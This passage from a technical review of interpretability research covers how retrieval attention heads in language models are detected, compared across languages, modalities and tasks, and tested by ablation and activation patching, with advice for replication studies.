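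**Language.** In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) translated Wu and colleagues' needles into German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans and hid them in Wikipedia text. All five languages, including English, shared 57.6% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5. Between 12% and 26% counted as retrieval heads in only one language. These figures depend on a low threshold. Patel and colleagues counted every head that scored at least 0.01, a tenth of Wu and colleagues' threshold, so 18% to 26% of all heads qualified.

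Patel and colleagues then put the needle in one language, usually English, and the question and answer in another. A "retrieval-transition head" is one that attends to the needle word whose translation the model is writing. They used another language model to match words between the languages, and when they checked its matches for Chinese against human annotation, about a third were wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest transition heads were mostly in layers 14 to 23 of 28, while 18 of the top 50 ordinary retrieval heads were in the last three layers. A study of this model could therefore report that retrieval happens in middle or late layers, depending on whether its needle test involves translation.

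The transition heads also mattered on tasks that required no translation. Masking the top 25 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on single-language reasoning tests by 37.3 points on average, compared with 19.5 points for the top 25 retrieval heads.

**Modality.** Vision-language models take images as well as text. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, gave eleven of them a picture and a description of an object in it, and the models had to write the coordinates of a box around the object. They scored heads by their attention to the right image region while the model wrote the coordinates. Three of the properties that Wu and colleagues had claimed for text retrieval heads recurred:

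- The heads were causal. Masking the top 20 lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, and masking 20 random heads had little effect.
- They were sparse, since those 20 were about 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads.
- They were universal, in that every model tested had them.

The "intrinsic" property also has a rough counterpart, because heads found in one model remained critical in others built on the same language model. With these heads masked, the models still wrote well-formed coordinates, but for the wrong place. Masking text retrieval heads damaged this task less than masking the visual ones, so the two sets differ at least in their strongest members.

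That experiment changes both the modality and what the model has to find. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept what the model has to find constant. They inserted a six-digit number into a video, either as speech or as an on-screen banner, and asked for the secret number. In eight models that process sound and video, 69% to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for both versions. The correlation between the full rankings was 0.88 to 0.92, and it was lower between spoken numbers and natural images. They conclude that what the model looks for matters more than the modality. They used only three combinations of video and number to detect the heads, although leaving out any one of them did not change the overall agreement.

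### Several mechanisms, or one pool of heads

These results could mean that a model has separate mechanisms for copying codes, translating passages and locating objects. They could instead mean that it has one large pool of retrieval heads with different strengths, and that each task and each cut-off selects a different part of that pool.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* argues against the second reading, concluding that the active heads are not just rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jaccard overlap between the heads active at one step and the fixed list was 0.35 when the list had 20 heads and 0.1236 when it had 100. But Jaccard overlap has to be low when one set is much larger than the other. With 13 active heads on average and a list of 100, it can reach only about 0.13, even if every active head is on the list. If both averages come from the same steps, an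 overlap of 0.1236 means that about 95% of the active heads were among the top 100, which is what a fixed pool of about that size would produce.

Patel and colleagues' two kinds of head show a similar pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 retrieval heads and the top 15 transition heads shared 2 heads each for English, German and Swahili, 6 for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. The top 100 lists shared 57 to 71 heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The two rankings largely contain the same heads in a different order. Looking only at the top 15 would have favoured the conclusion that the mechanisms are separate.

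Overlap between the heads used in two tasks cannot settle the dispute by itself, because one head can do different jobs. Yang and colleagues found a head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that writes words for "city" when the requested answer is a capital and words for "company" when it is the maker of a product. Activations from a related task that uses some of the same heads did not help the model with the original task.

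### The cross-task experiment

To separate the two readings, a replicator has to find heads on task A, ablate them and test the model on task B, then repeat this with the tasks swapped. Both searches should use the same detection method and select the same number of heads. The replicator then sorts the heads into those found only on A, those found only on B and those found on both, ablates each group in turn, and measures the effect on new samples of both tasks. The controls are ablating random heads from the same layers and testing on a task that needs no retrieval.

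If the tasks have separate mechanisms, removing the heads found only on A should damage A but not B, and removing those found only on B should do the reverse. If both tasks share one pool of heads, either removal should damage both, by an amount that depends on how strong the removed heads are and not on which task was used to find them. If removing the A heads damages both tasks but removing the B heads damages only B, B probably uses A's mechanism plus a further step, such as translation.

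Huangfu and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in both directions. Task A was a text needle test, and task B was transcribing text, tables and formulas from images. They removed 20 heads from one general vision-language model and 27 from another, about 6% of the heads in each.

| Heads removed | Measure | Qwen2-VL-2B, before → after | Qwen3-VL-2B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle-test heads | Error in transcribing text | 0.11 → 0.62 | 0.01 → 0.17 |
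| Needle-test heads | Table score | 0.67 → 0.16 | 0.62 → 0.13 |
| Needle-test heads | Formula score | 0.96 → 0.35 | 0.97 → 0.53 |
| Text-transcription heads | Needle-test recall | 0.91 → 0.36 | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| Table heads | Needle-test recall | 0.91 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.41 |
| Formula heads | Needle-test recall | 0.91 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.34 |

In 5 of the 6 pairings of model and content, removing the heads identified by either task impaired performance on the other. The exception was text transcription in Qwen3-VL-2B, where removing the transcription heads barely affected performance on the needle test. Huangfu and colleagues also removed the heads identified by both tasks and tested the models on questions that require looking at an image but no copying. This did no significantly greater harm than removing random heads, so general damage to vision is an unlikely explanation for the impairment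 across tasks.

The needle-test list shared 13 to 17 of its top 20 heads with each transcription list, so removing one list also removed most of the other. Damage to both tasks was therefore likely even if the few unshared heads on each list belong to separate mechanisms. Testing whether they do would require removing the unshared heads on their own.

The result can also depend on how many heads are removed. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing the top 20 transcription heads left needle test scores unchanged, and the effect appeared only with 27. A replicator who had stopped at 20 might have reported that transcription and the needle test use separate mechanisms. Replicators can guard against this mistake by removing different numbers of heads.

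Other studies have run the experiment in one direction. Wang and colleagues took the heads that responded to both spoken and displayed numbers and removed them during eight other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing 14 such heads lowered the score on a visual mathematics test by 22.3 points more than removing random heads did. Removing 14 heads found with natural images lowered it by only 2.5 points more. This shows that heads found with a simple code also matter for tasks very different from reading codes. But the same result would appear if those heads were important for almost everything, and the study cannot rule that out because all eight tasks need evidence from an image or document.

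Zhang, Yin and colleagues provide evidence for a common pool of heads in a text-only model. They used 70 natural questions to find 32 heads, and masking these almost eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's performance on the needle test. Masking 32 heads found on the needle test itself reduced performance less. They changed the scoring rule as well as the task, so the task alone may not explain the difference.

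Transfer can also vary with the second task and the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) looked for heads that recognise which task a set of solved examples illustrates. It identified these heads on one dataset, SST-2, and tested the effect of ablating them on six others. In three Llama models, accuracy fell almost to zero on three datasets and fell less on two others. The effects were weaker overall in two Qwen models. Although these are not retrieval heads, the result is a reason to test more than one task B before calling a mechanism general.

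For tasks that end in copying a string, the evidence favours a common pool of heads that differ in strength. The evidence is much less clear for translation and natural images. In their main masking experiments, Patel and colleagues compare both kinds of head on the same benchmarks but do not test each kind on the needle task used to identify the other. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues remove text heads during a visual task. The reverse test would remove visual heads during a text needle task.

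The most useful pair of text tasks would be a random-code needle test and NoLiMa, with a detector that can score non-literal retrieval. The model would have to do well on both before any ablation, which excludes Qwen3-4B at 32,000 tokens. Both tasks would use texts of equal length with needles at the same positions, so that length and position don't affect the comparison.

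## Finding the layers and heads, and checking whether detection methods agree

A replicator comparing a random-code needle test with NoLiMa needs a detection method that works on both, but Wu and colleagues built their copy score only for copying. Later methods measure how strongly a head attends from the question to the right passage, how well it distinguishes that passage from similar ones, or how much its output raises the answer's score. These methods often pick different heads in the same model. Before treating such a difference as a failed replication, the replicator has to know what each method measures and how much two lists of heads would overlap by chance.

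### Scores that use only attention

A formula makes Wu and colleagues' copying rule exact. When the model generates a token $y_t$, let $j^*$ be the position with the head's highest attention weight and $x_{j^*}$ the token there. In the notation of Gema and colleagues, the head earns

$$c_t = \mathbf{1}[\,j^* \in \text{needle}\,]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,x_{j^*} = y_t\,]$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

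The copy score counts only the position a head attends to most, so a head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the right token and 0.31 to the first token of the prompt scores zero, the same as a head that ignores the needle. On NoLiMa, the best head's mean score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on ordinary needle tests. Gema and colleagues attribute the low score to the requirement that the attended token match the generated one, but the way the score is normalized may also contribute. The score is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies, and a NoLiMa answer is usually a single name. If the score still divides by the length of the needle, a head that perfectly copies a one-token name from a 12-token needle gets only 0.08.

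The QRHead method drops the matching rule and measures attention from the question to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, first compute a score for each document $d$ in the prompt:

$$s_h(d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in d} A^h_{ij}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens and $A^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from question token $i$ to document token $j$. A head's QRHead score is $s_h$ summed over the relevant documents and averaged over the examples. Because a token's attention weights sum to one, the score is the average share of a question token's attention that goes to those documents.

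To use the method, a researcher must know which documents are relevant but doesn't need to know the answer, and the evidence doesn't have to contain the answer's words. However, the score covers only the question's tokens, so it misses heads that attend to the evidence only while the model is generating its answer. It also ignores how much a head attends to everything else.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, start from that last weakness. Their work concerns reranking, which means sorting the documents that a search engine has returned so that the most relevant come first. They keep Zhang and colleagues' document score but compare the relevant document $d^+$ with the irrelevant ones $d_i^-$:

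$$S_{\text{CoRe}}(h) = \frac{\exp(s_h(d^+)/t)}{\exp(s_h(d^+)/t) + \sum_i \exp(s_h(d_i^-)/t)}$$

A hypothetical example with two documents and $t = 0.1$ shows the difference. Head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.50 to the irrelevant one. Head B gives them 0.10 and 0.02. QRHead ranks A first, but the CoRe scores are 0.12 for A and 0.69 for B, because only B gives more attention to the relevant document than to the irrelevant one.

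Tran and colleagues detected heads using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with one relevant passage and 49 others that a search model had rated as similar to the question. They kept the eight highest-scoring heads in each model. The contrast helps most where the wrong documents closely resemble the right one. On Quora, a task of finding duplicate questions, Mistral-7B scored 85.2 out of 100 when its CoRe heads sorted the documents and 71.5 when its QRHeads did.

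A replication has to state the temperature $t$ to fully specify its detector, because $t$ can change which heads are chosen. At 0.001, a head's score is close to a yes-or-no record of whether the relevant document received the most attention. At 0.1, when the document scores are much smaller than $t$, the head's score is nearly linear and ranks heads by how far the relevant document exceeds the average one. Tran and colleagues used 0.001 for Mistral and Granite and 0.1 for Llama and Qwen. They describe the results as stable across temperatures, but they report in their appendix that Mistral's heads depend strongly on the setting. Raising $t$ to 0.1 lowers Mistral's average reranking score from 50.9 to 48.8, about the same as with QRHead (48.9). Llama's average barely moves, but its Quora score drops from 82.3 to 74.5 when $t$ changes from 0.1 to 0.01. Temperature affects only the choice of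 heads, so at least some of the chosen heads must have changed.

### A score that includes what a head writes

None of these scores looks at the OV part of a head. Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), does. It takes the head's contribution to the answer's logit from each source position $j$, $\phi_j = u_y^{\top}(\alpha_j W_O v_j)$, and compares the needle with the rest of the text:

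$$\Phi^+ = \sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j,\qquad \Phi^- = \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j,\qquad S_{\text{LOCOS}}(h) = \text{mean}\,(\Phi^+ - \Phi^-)$$

The needle has $n$ tokens and the head can attend to $N$ positions. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. The mean covers every step at which the model writes a correct answer token, in trials it answered correctly.

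Gema and colleagues describe two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki", and detection methods score them differently. The copy score does not count this attention for either head, because those words are not the generated token. A score that adds up attention scores the head with a weight of 0.30 almost four times as high as the head with a weight of 0.08, although the first contributes almost nothing to the answer. LOCOS ranks the second head higher, which contributes 1.3 logit points, or about 16 per unit of attention. Presumably, attending to "Eiffel Tower" can supply "Yuki" because earlier layers have already copied information about the person to that position.

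Gema and colleagues work through the full calculation for the second head, using invented figures. The needle has 12 tokens in a text of 3,000, and those tokens contribute 4.7. The other 2,988 contribute 58.3, which is 0.23 when scaled to the needle's length. The head's score for this step is therefore 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. In this example, more than nine-tenths of what the head adds to the answer's logit comes from outside the needle. LOCOS still ranks the head highly because it compares the needle's contribution with that of an equally long stretch of other text, so a high score doesn't mean that most of a head's effect comes from the needle.

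LOCOS works only when the answers are known and the model can produce them. If other passages in the text also point to the answer, $\Phi^-$ rises and the score falls, so the method can miss heads that combine information from several places. It can also miss a head whose output becomes useful only after later layers have transformed it.

### Scoring a whole layer

Some methods score layers directly, and here the way of combining the heads can decide the result. Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, gave models questions from MuSiQue, which require several linked facts, together with paragraphs that contain those facts. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over the layer's $H$ heads and gave each paragraph $p$ the highest average weight from any question token to any of its tokens:

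$$a_l(p) = \max_{i\in q,\; j\in p}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{l,h}_{ij}$$

They then ranked the paragraphs and recorded the average rank of the right one, which they call the layer's retrieval accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, only certain layers ranked the right paragraph highly, most of them in the second half of the model. Earlier layers tended to favour the paragraph for the first sub-question, and later layers did better on sub-questions that depend on its answer. Retrieval accuracy in the same model might therefore peak at an earlier layer for a question that needs only one fact.

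Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ILRe*, wanted a single layer that could pick out the useful tokens of a very long text, so that the model would not have to process the whole text in every layer. They took the maximum over heads instead of the average:

$$a_l(j) = \max_{h,\; i\in q} A^{l,h}_{ij}$$

They measured how much of a hidden text each layer recovered and chose the lowest-numbered layer among those with the highest recall. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for contexts of a million tokens, this was layer 3 of 32. They report that the chosen layer is typically in the first half of the model.

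The two results are compatible because Fu and colleagues average attention across a layer's heads, while Liang and colleagues take the maximum. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 gives a needle token a weight of 0.5 and the other 31 give it zero. The average is 0.016, which other tokens could easily beat, but the maximum is 0.5, so a layer with one excellent retrieval head does well only on the second measure. Liang and colleagues also break ties in favour of lower layers, because the model can skip everything above the chosen layer. Layer 3 would therefore be chosen over a later layer with the same recall.

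The set-up may also lower the recall of later layers. While the model read the long text, the layers below the one being tested could attend only to the first few tokens and a sliding window of recent ones, so a later layer's input had passed through more of these restricted layers. Layer 3 is a good place for an engineer to stop reading early, but it would be a mistake to cite it as the place where the model retrieves.

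### Where the methods point

The table gives the depth of the highest-scoring parts of each model. The medians for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are calculated from Tran and colleagues' lists of the top eight heads under each method. The ranges for the LOCOS models cover the ten highest-scoring groups of heads, where the heads in each group share one set of keys and values.

| Detection method | Model | Layers with the highest scores |
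|---|---|---|
| Copy score on needle tests | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 to 27 of 32, median 16 |
| QRHead | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 to 20 of 32, median 14 |
| CoRe | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 to 14 of 32, median 13 |
| Copy score on needle tests | Mistral-7B | 12 to 30 of 32, median 18 |
| QRHead | Mistral-7B | 15 to 20 of 32, median 18 |
| CoRe | Mistral-7B | 9 to 18 of 32, median 15 |
| LOCOS | Qwen3-8B | 29 to 34 of 36 |
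| LOCOS | Qwen3-14B | 30 to 38 of 40 |
| LOCOS | Qwen3-32B | 54 to 62 of 64 |
| LOCOS | Gemma-3-27B | 41 to 53 of 62 |
| LOCOS | Gemma-3-12B | 0 to 47 of 48 |
| LOCOS | OLMo-3.1-32B | 27 to 57 of 64 |
| AttentionRetriever | Llama-3.2-3B | Mostly in the second half |
| ILRe | Llama-3.1-8B, long-context version | 3 of 32 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that CoRe heads lie in lower layers than the heads found by the other two methods. This is true on average, but in Llama-3.1-8B the median layer of the CoRe heads is only one below that of the QRHead heads, and the lowest head on any of the three lists is a needle-test head in layer 5. The spread differs more clearly, since the needle-test heads span 23 layers of Llama and the CoRe heads span 7.

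Tran and colleagues also removed the top half of the layers and found that the CoRe heads sorted documents almost as well as before. This saves memory but adds little evidence about where the model retrieves information, because removing upper layers cannot change the attention weights in lower ones. The heads in layers 8 to 14 therefore had to give the same results.

The removal experiment casts doubt on the table's apparent pattern, in which retrieval happens in the middle of Llama and near the end of Qwen3. When Tran and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, removing the top half of the layers again made little difference, so the useful CoRe heads in that model must be mostly in the bottom half. In the three larger Qwen3 models, all of the top LOCOS groups are in the last quarter of the layers. This difference is more likely due to the detection method than to model size. Gema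 and colleagues also computed copy scores for their own models and found heads in early and middle layers that LOCOS did not identify. They warn that their map does not locate the retrieval circuitry and that a claim based on it alone would fail under another detector.

A likely explanation is that the methods pick up different stages of retrieval, such as those in Variengien and Winsor's patching experiments. QRHead and CoRe measure attention at the question, where the model may be working out which passage is relevant. LOCOS measures what reaches the answer's logit as the model writes the answer.

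### How much overlap chance would produce

Two random sets of $k$ heads from a model with $M$ heads share $k^2/M$ heads on average. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 8 share an average of 0.06 heads, two sets of 32 share 1, and two sets of 64 share 4.

This baseline is too easy to beat if both methods prefer the same layers. A stricter baseline keeps each list's number of heads per layer and shuffles only the head indices within each layer. The fourth column gives this stricter baseline, calculated from the published lists.

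| Methods compared | Model | Shared in top 8 | Chance in top 8, same layers | Shared in top 32 | Shared in top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRe and copy score | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.03 | 16 | 30 |
| CoRe and copy score | Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.25 | 19 | 35 |
| CoRe and QRHead | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.53 | 27 | 53 |
| CoRe and QRHead | Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.22 | 25 | 48 |

CoRe and QRHead share 3 of their top 8 heads in Llama, far more than either baseline predicts, even though most of the heads on both lists are in layers 13 and 14. Tran and colleagues ran both methods on the same questions, so the differences between their lists come from the formula alone. CoRe's top 8 heads have no overlap with the needle test's top 8, but neither would about 94% of random pairs of lists. The two lists therefore agree no better than chance, which doesn't mean that the methods detect opposite things. This comparison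 changes the task as well as the formula.

Sampling noise cannot explain the disagreement. When Tran and colleagues repeated CoRe detection in Llama with fresh samples of 1,000 questions, two runs shared 7.3 of 8 heads on average. A comparison between methods needs a figure like this, because the overlap between repeated runs of one method sets the upper limit for its overlap with another.

The methods agree much more on longer lists. In Llama, CoRe and the copy score share none of their top 8 heads but 16 of their top 32, against 1 expected by chance. That is a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, compared with 0.73 for CoRe and QRHead. The methods largely agree on a pool of a few dozen heads but disagree about which rank highest. Patel and colleagues' lists for ordinary retrieval and for translation showed the same pattern.

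A claim about the model's own retrieval has to consider the longer lists of heads, because Wu and colleagues had to mask about 50 heads before needle scores fell below half. Tran and colleagues discount the longer lists because reranking on Natural Questions worked best with only 4 heads in Llama and 9 in Mistral. But reranking shows how useful a head's attention is to an outside program that sorts documents, not which heads the model relies on to answer.

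Zhang and colleagues compared QRHead with the copy score in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the two methods shared 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. They interpret the overlap of 8 as a sign of distinct roles, although it is eight times the chance level. Tran and colleagues' figures imply a larger overlap for the same two methods in the same model. Their list of 32 CoRe heads shares 27 with QRHead and 16 with the copy score, so QRHead and the copy score must share at least 11. Zhang and colleagues detected QRHeads with questions about long chat histories, while Tran and colleagues used search queries, which may account for the difference. The overlap between two methods therefore also depends on the data used for detection, and a replication should report both the overlap and the data.

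### The evidence for LOCOS

Agreement between methods cannot show which list is better. For that, Gema and colleagues removed the heads that each method had found and measured the damage. They detected LOCOS heads with NoLiMa prompts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens in six models, three from the Qwen3 family, two from Gemma 3 and one from OLMo 3.1. They then ablated up to 50 heads and tested each model on 800 NoLiMa items that they had kept out of detection. The ablation replaced a head's query vector with its average, so that the head could no longer choose where to look according to the question. (An appendix on the software describes setting the query vectors to zero, so anyone repeating the test should check the released code.)

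The outcome measure was ROUGE-L, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before ablation. Removing 5 LOCOS heads lowered this to 0.321, while removing the 5 heads with the highest copy scores on needle tests left it at 0.406. Removing 50 heads lowered the score to 0.000 with LOCOS and to 0.292 with the needle-test copy scores. Choosing heads by their copy scores on NoLiMa itself had even less effect, leaving the score at 0.337. Removing random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402, whatever the number removed. Across the six models tested, removing 50 LOCOS heads brought five close to zero and Qwen3-32B to 0.077.

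The 0.292 is the best result for an earlier method, but the comparison included only one, the copy score. Gema and colleagues did not test QRHead or CoRe, which also work without matching words and would have been stronger baselines. They did test a version of LOCOS that still contrasts the needle with other text but uses only attention weights, which is a useful substitute. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads this version identified left a score of 0.148, so about half of LOCOS's advantage over the copy score in this model remains without any information about what the heads write.

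Results for the attention-only version varied between models. It did much worse than LOCOS in Qwen3-32B (0.346 against 0.077, where a lower score after removing heads is better) and about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. In Gemma-3-27B, it did better than LOCOS. Removing the 20 heads it selected left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS, and its heads still did more damage when 50 were removed. Including the OV part made detection more dependable across the six models but did not improve it in every one.

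The main result could seem circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so removing them must lower it whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues responded by removing the 50 heads with the lowest LOCOS scores, all negative. They say these heads also contribute strongly to the answer, but mainly from outside the needle. Task scores stayed near the baseline, as they did when random heads were removed.

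This control weakens the objection but does not rule it out. A head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle, as Gema and colleagues' derivation shows. Removing such a head should not harm the answer. A stricter control would remove only heads that raise the answer's logit as much as the top LOCOS heads do, but by reading text outside the needle.

Other tests make it unlikely that LOCOS just finds heads that matter for any output. Accuracy on capital-city style associations, popular trivia and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal under the same ablation. Performance on literal needle tests fell in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so the list contains heads that serve both literal and non-literal retrieval.

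The damage also carried over to other long-text tasks, but less uniformly. With 50 LOCOS heads removed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, in which the model must track objects as people move them in a long story. Across six models and these two tasks, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing heads chosen by the copy score did more harm in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1. A method that does clearly best on NoLiMa, the task used to select its heads, is therefore not always the best at finding heads that matter for other tasks.

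### Whether LOCOS favours late layers by construction

LOCOS multiplies a head's output directly by the unembedding vector, which leaves out the effect of later layers. This matters little for heads in the last layers, but an early head's output passes through many more attention and MLP blocks, which can amplify, cancel or transform it. An early head that supplies essential information in a form that only later layers can convert into "Yuki" would score close to zero. LOCOS heads could therefore be concentrated in late layers more because of the formula than because of where the model retrieves information.

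Gema and colleagues raise this objection and ran two checks. In one, on Gemma-3-27B, they replaced the direct multiplication with a tuned lens, a linear map trained for each layer to predict the model's final output from its intermediate state. Most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, but the check also found two heads in layer 11 that the original score had missed. The lens can correct only for later processing that is roughly linear, which excludes MLP blocks.

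The other check used activation patching in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers ran each model once with the needle intact and once with it removed or scrambled. They copied one head's activation from the intact run into the other run and measured how far the correct answer's logit rose relative to the strongest competing answer's. The rest of the model runs normally, so this method includes the effects of later layers. The ten strongest heads were again late, in layers 22 to 35 of Qwen3-8B and 35 to 45 of Gemma-3-12B.

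But patching and LOCOS mostly identified different heads. Their top 10 lists shared 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Two random lists would share about 0.1 heads on average, or about 0.5 in Qwen3-8B if both were drawn from the same six late layers, so the agreement is real but weak. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also ranked several heads in layer 0 highly, but patching did not. Those high rankings may be errors caused by the direct multiplication, or the heads may belong to a redundant group in which no single head makes much difference. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

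Patching also tends to favor later heads in this design. A head that prepares the search, for instance by representing that the question asks for a person, does much the same thing whether or not the needle is there. Copying its activation into the run without the needle changes little, and the later heads would still have nothing to find. The test can detect only heads that come after the model has read the needle, and these will tend to lie later. It supports the claim that the answer reaches the output through late heads in these two models, but it cannot show that earlier heads are unimportant for finding the needle.

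Changing the question while leaving the needle in place could reveal an effect from those earlier heads. A replicator could run this version of the experiment on Qwen3-8B and compute CoRe and LOCOS scores on the same prompts. If the heads that respond to a changed question match the CoRe list and those that respond to a missing needle match the LOCOS list, the two methods are detecting successive stages of retrieval. If both experiments identify the same late heads, the CoRe heads in the middle layers would look more like a readable by-product than a step the answer depends on.

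## Testing by intervention whether the located parts do the retrieving

A detection method gives a replicator a list of candidate heads. To learn whether the model retrieves with those heads, the replicator has to interfere with them and see what happens to the answer. For the passphrase task, a full test has six steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on new prompts. Record whether it writes the right passphrase, and also how far the passphrase's logits lie above those of a wrong one.
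2. Ablate the candidate heads, first a few and then more, up to the whole list.
3. Ablate the same number of other heads from the same layers, with several random draws.
4. Repeat both ablations on ordinary text, to check fluency, and on a task that needs no lookup.
5. Change the passphrase in the document, then restore the candidate heads' original activations and see whether the original answer comes back.
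6. Move the heads' activations into a different prompt to see what they carry.

Ablation tests necessity, the controls test specificity, and restoration tests sufficiency. The details of each step can change the result.

### What to put in place of a head's output

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output into an average over many prompts and a deviation that depends on the current prompt:

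$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, $\mu + \delta(x')$, so later layers receive a normal-looking signal with the wrong content.

The choice matters most when $\mu$ is large. Later layers adapted to $\mu$ during training, so zeroing it can disrupt them even if the head carries nothing about the passphrase. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average has to come from prompts with different passphrases. If every reference prompt contained K7Q2M, the average would contain it too, and the ablated head would still supply it.

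Zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results in many models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, and the reported loss was 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the methods on individual units in grammar tests. The losses correlated at 0.988 or more in models from five families, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five families are close to zero, so the two methods do almost the same thing, whereas GPT-2's averages often differ from zero. A replicator can therefore inspect the candidate heads' average outputs before deciding how much to rely on zero ablation alone.

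*Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean ablation, a gentler method than zero ablation, often did not distinguish one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zero ablation, and it treats a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces their output.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) compared swapping a component's activation with deleting it, for factual recall in GPT-2 small. If an activation from another prompt disturbs the answer more than deletion does, the component probably carries content specific to the prompt. A retrieval head should show this pattern, because a wrong passphrase ought to disturb the answer more than a missing one.

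### How to corrupt the prompt

To test restoration by activation patching, the experimenter corrupts the prompt and puts back one component's activation from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two kinds of corruption in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens, while token replacement swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL five layers at a time. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 of 48, but token replacement hardly showed this peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. A researcher who used only noise would have reported a much sharper location for factual recall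 than one who used only token replacement. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise result is false, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

Their case against noise comes from a task that requires in-context retrieval. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small has to write "Mary", and heads known as name movers copy the name. On normal prompts, these heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to "John" as they had to "Mary". With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. The noise therefore disrupted the name movers as well as removing the information they needed. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers fully recovered the answer after token replacement, but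 only about halfway after noise.

Three other choices also moved the apparent location:

- **Measure.** Zhang and Nanda compared the patching effect at the last token of the subject with the effect at its middle tokens. After token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured the answer's probability but 1.22 when they measured the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Probability can also miss heads that work against the answer, because corruption may already have pushed it close to zero.
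- **Number of layers.** Patching several adjacent layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding up the effects of the single layers. A result of this kind belongs to the whole window of layers.
- **Corrupted token.** Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. Changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

The last result applies to the passphrase, so two competent replications could find different heads if one edits the document and the other edits the question.

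Token replacement works only if both versions have the same number of tokens, since one extra token shifts every position after it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore patches only corruptions that preserve length and drops any example in which the token counts differ. With random passphrases, the experimenter can generate new ones until one has the right number of tokens.

A simple check of the patching software is to replace an activation with itself, which should change nothing. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) applied this identity test to five models. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B failed it, and their patching results were weak or unstable. The study treats those results as a corrupted signal rather than evidence about the models. Replications on retrieval heads often use Qwen and Gemma models, so anyone patching these models should run the identity test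 first.

### Which controls the candidate heads have to beat

Ablating heads at random shows how much damage to expect from removing any part of the model. One random draw is not enough, because the damage can vary widely between draws. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ablated five random heads, the loss on GSM8K averaged 5.99, with a standard deviation of 5.82. The random heads should also come from the same layers as the candidates. Otherwise, a difference between early and late layers could be mistaken for a difference between retrieval heads and other heads.

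Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into their measure of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{candidates removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}$$

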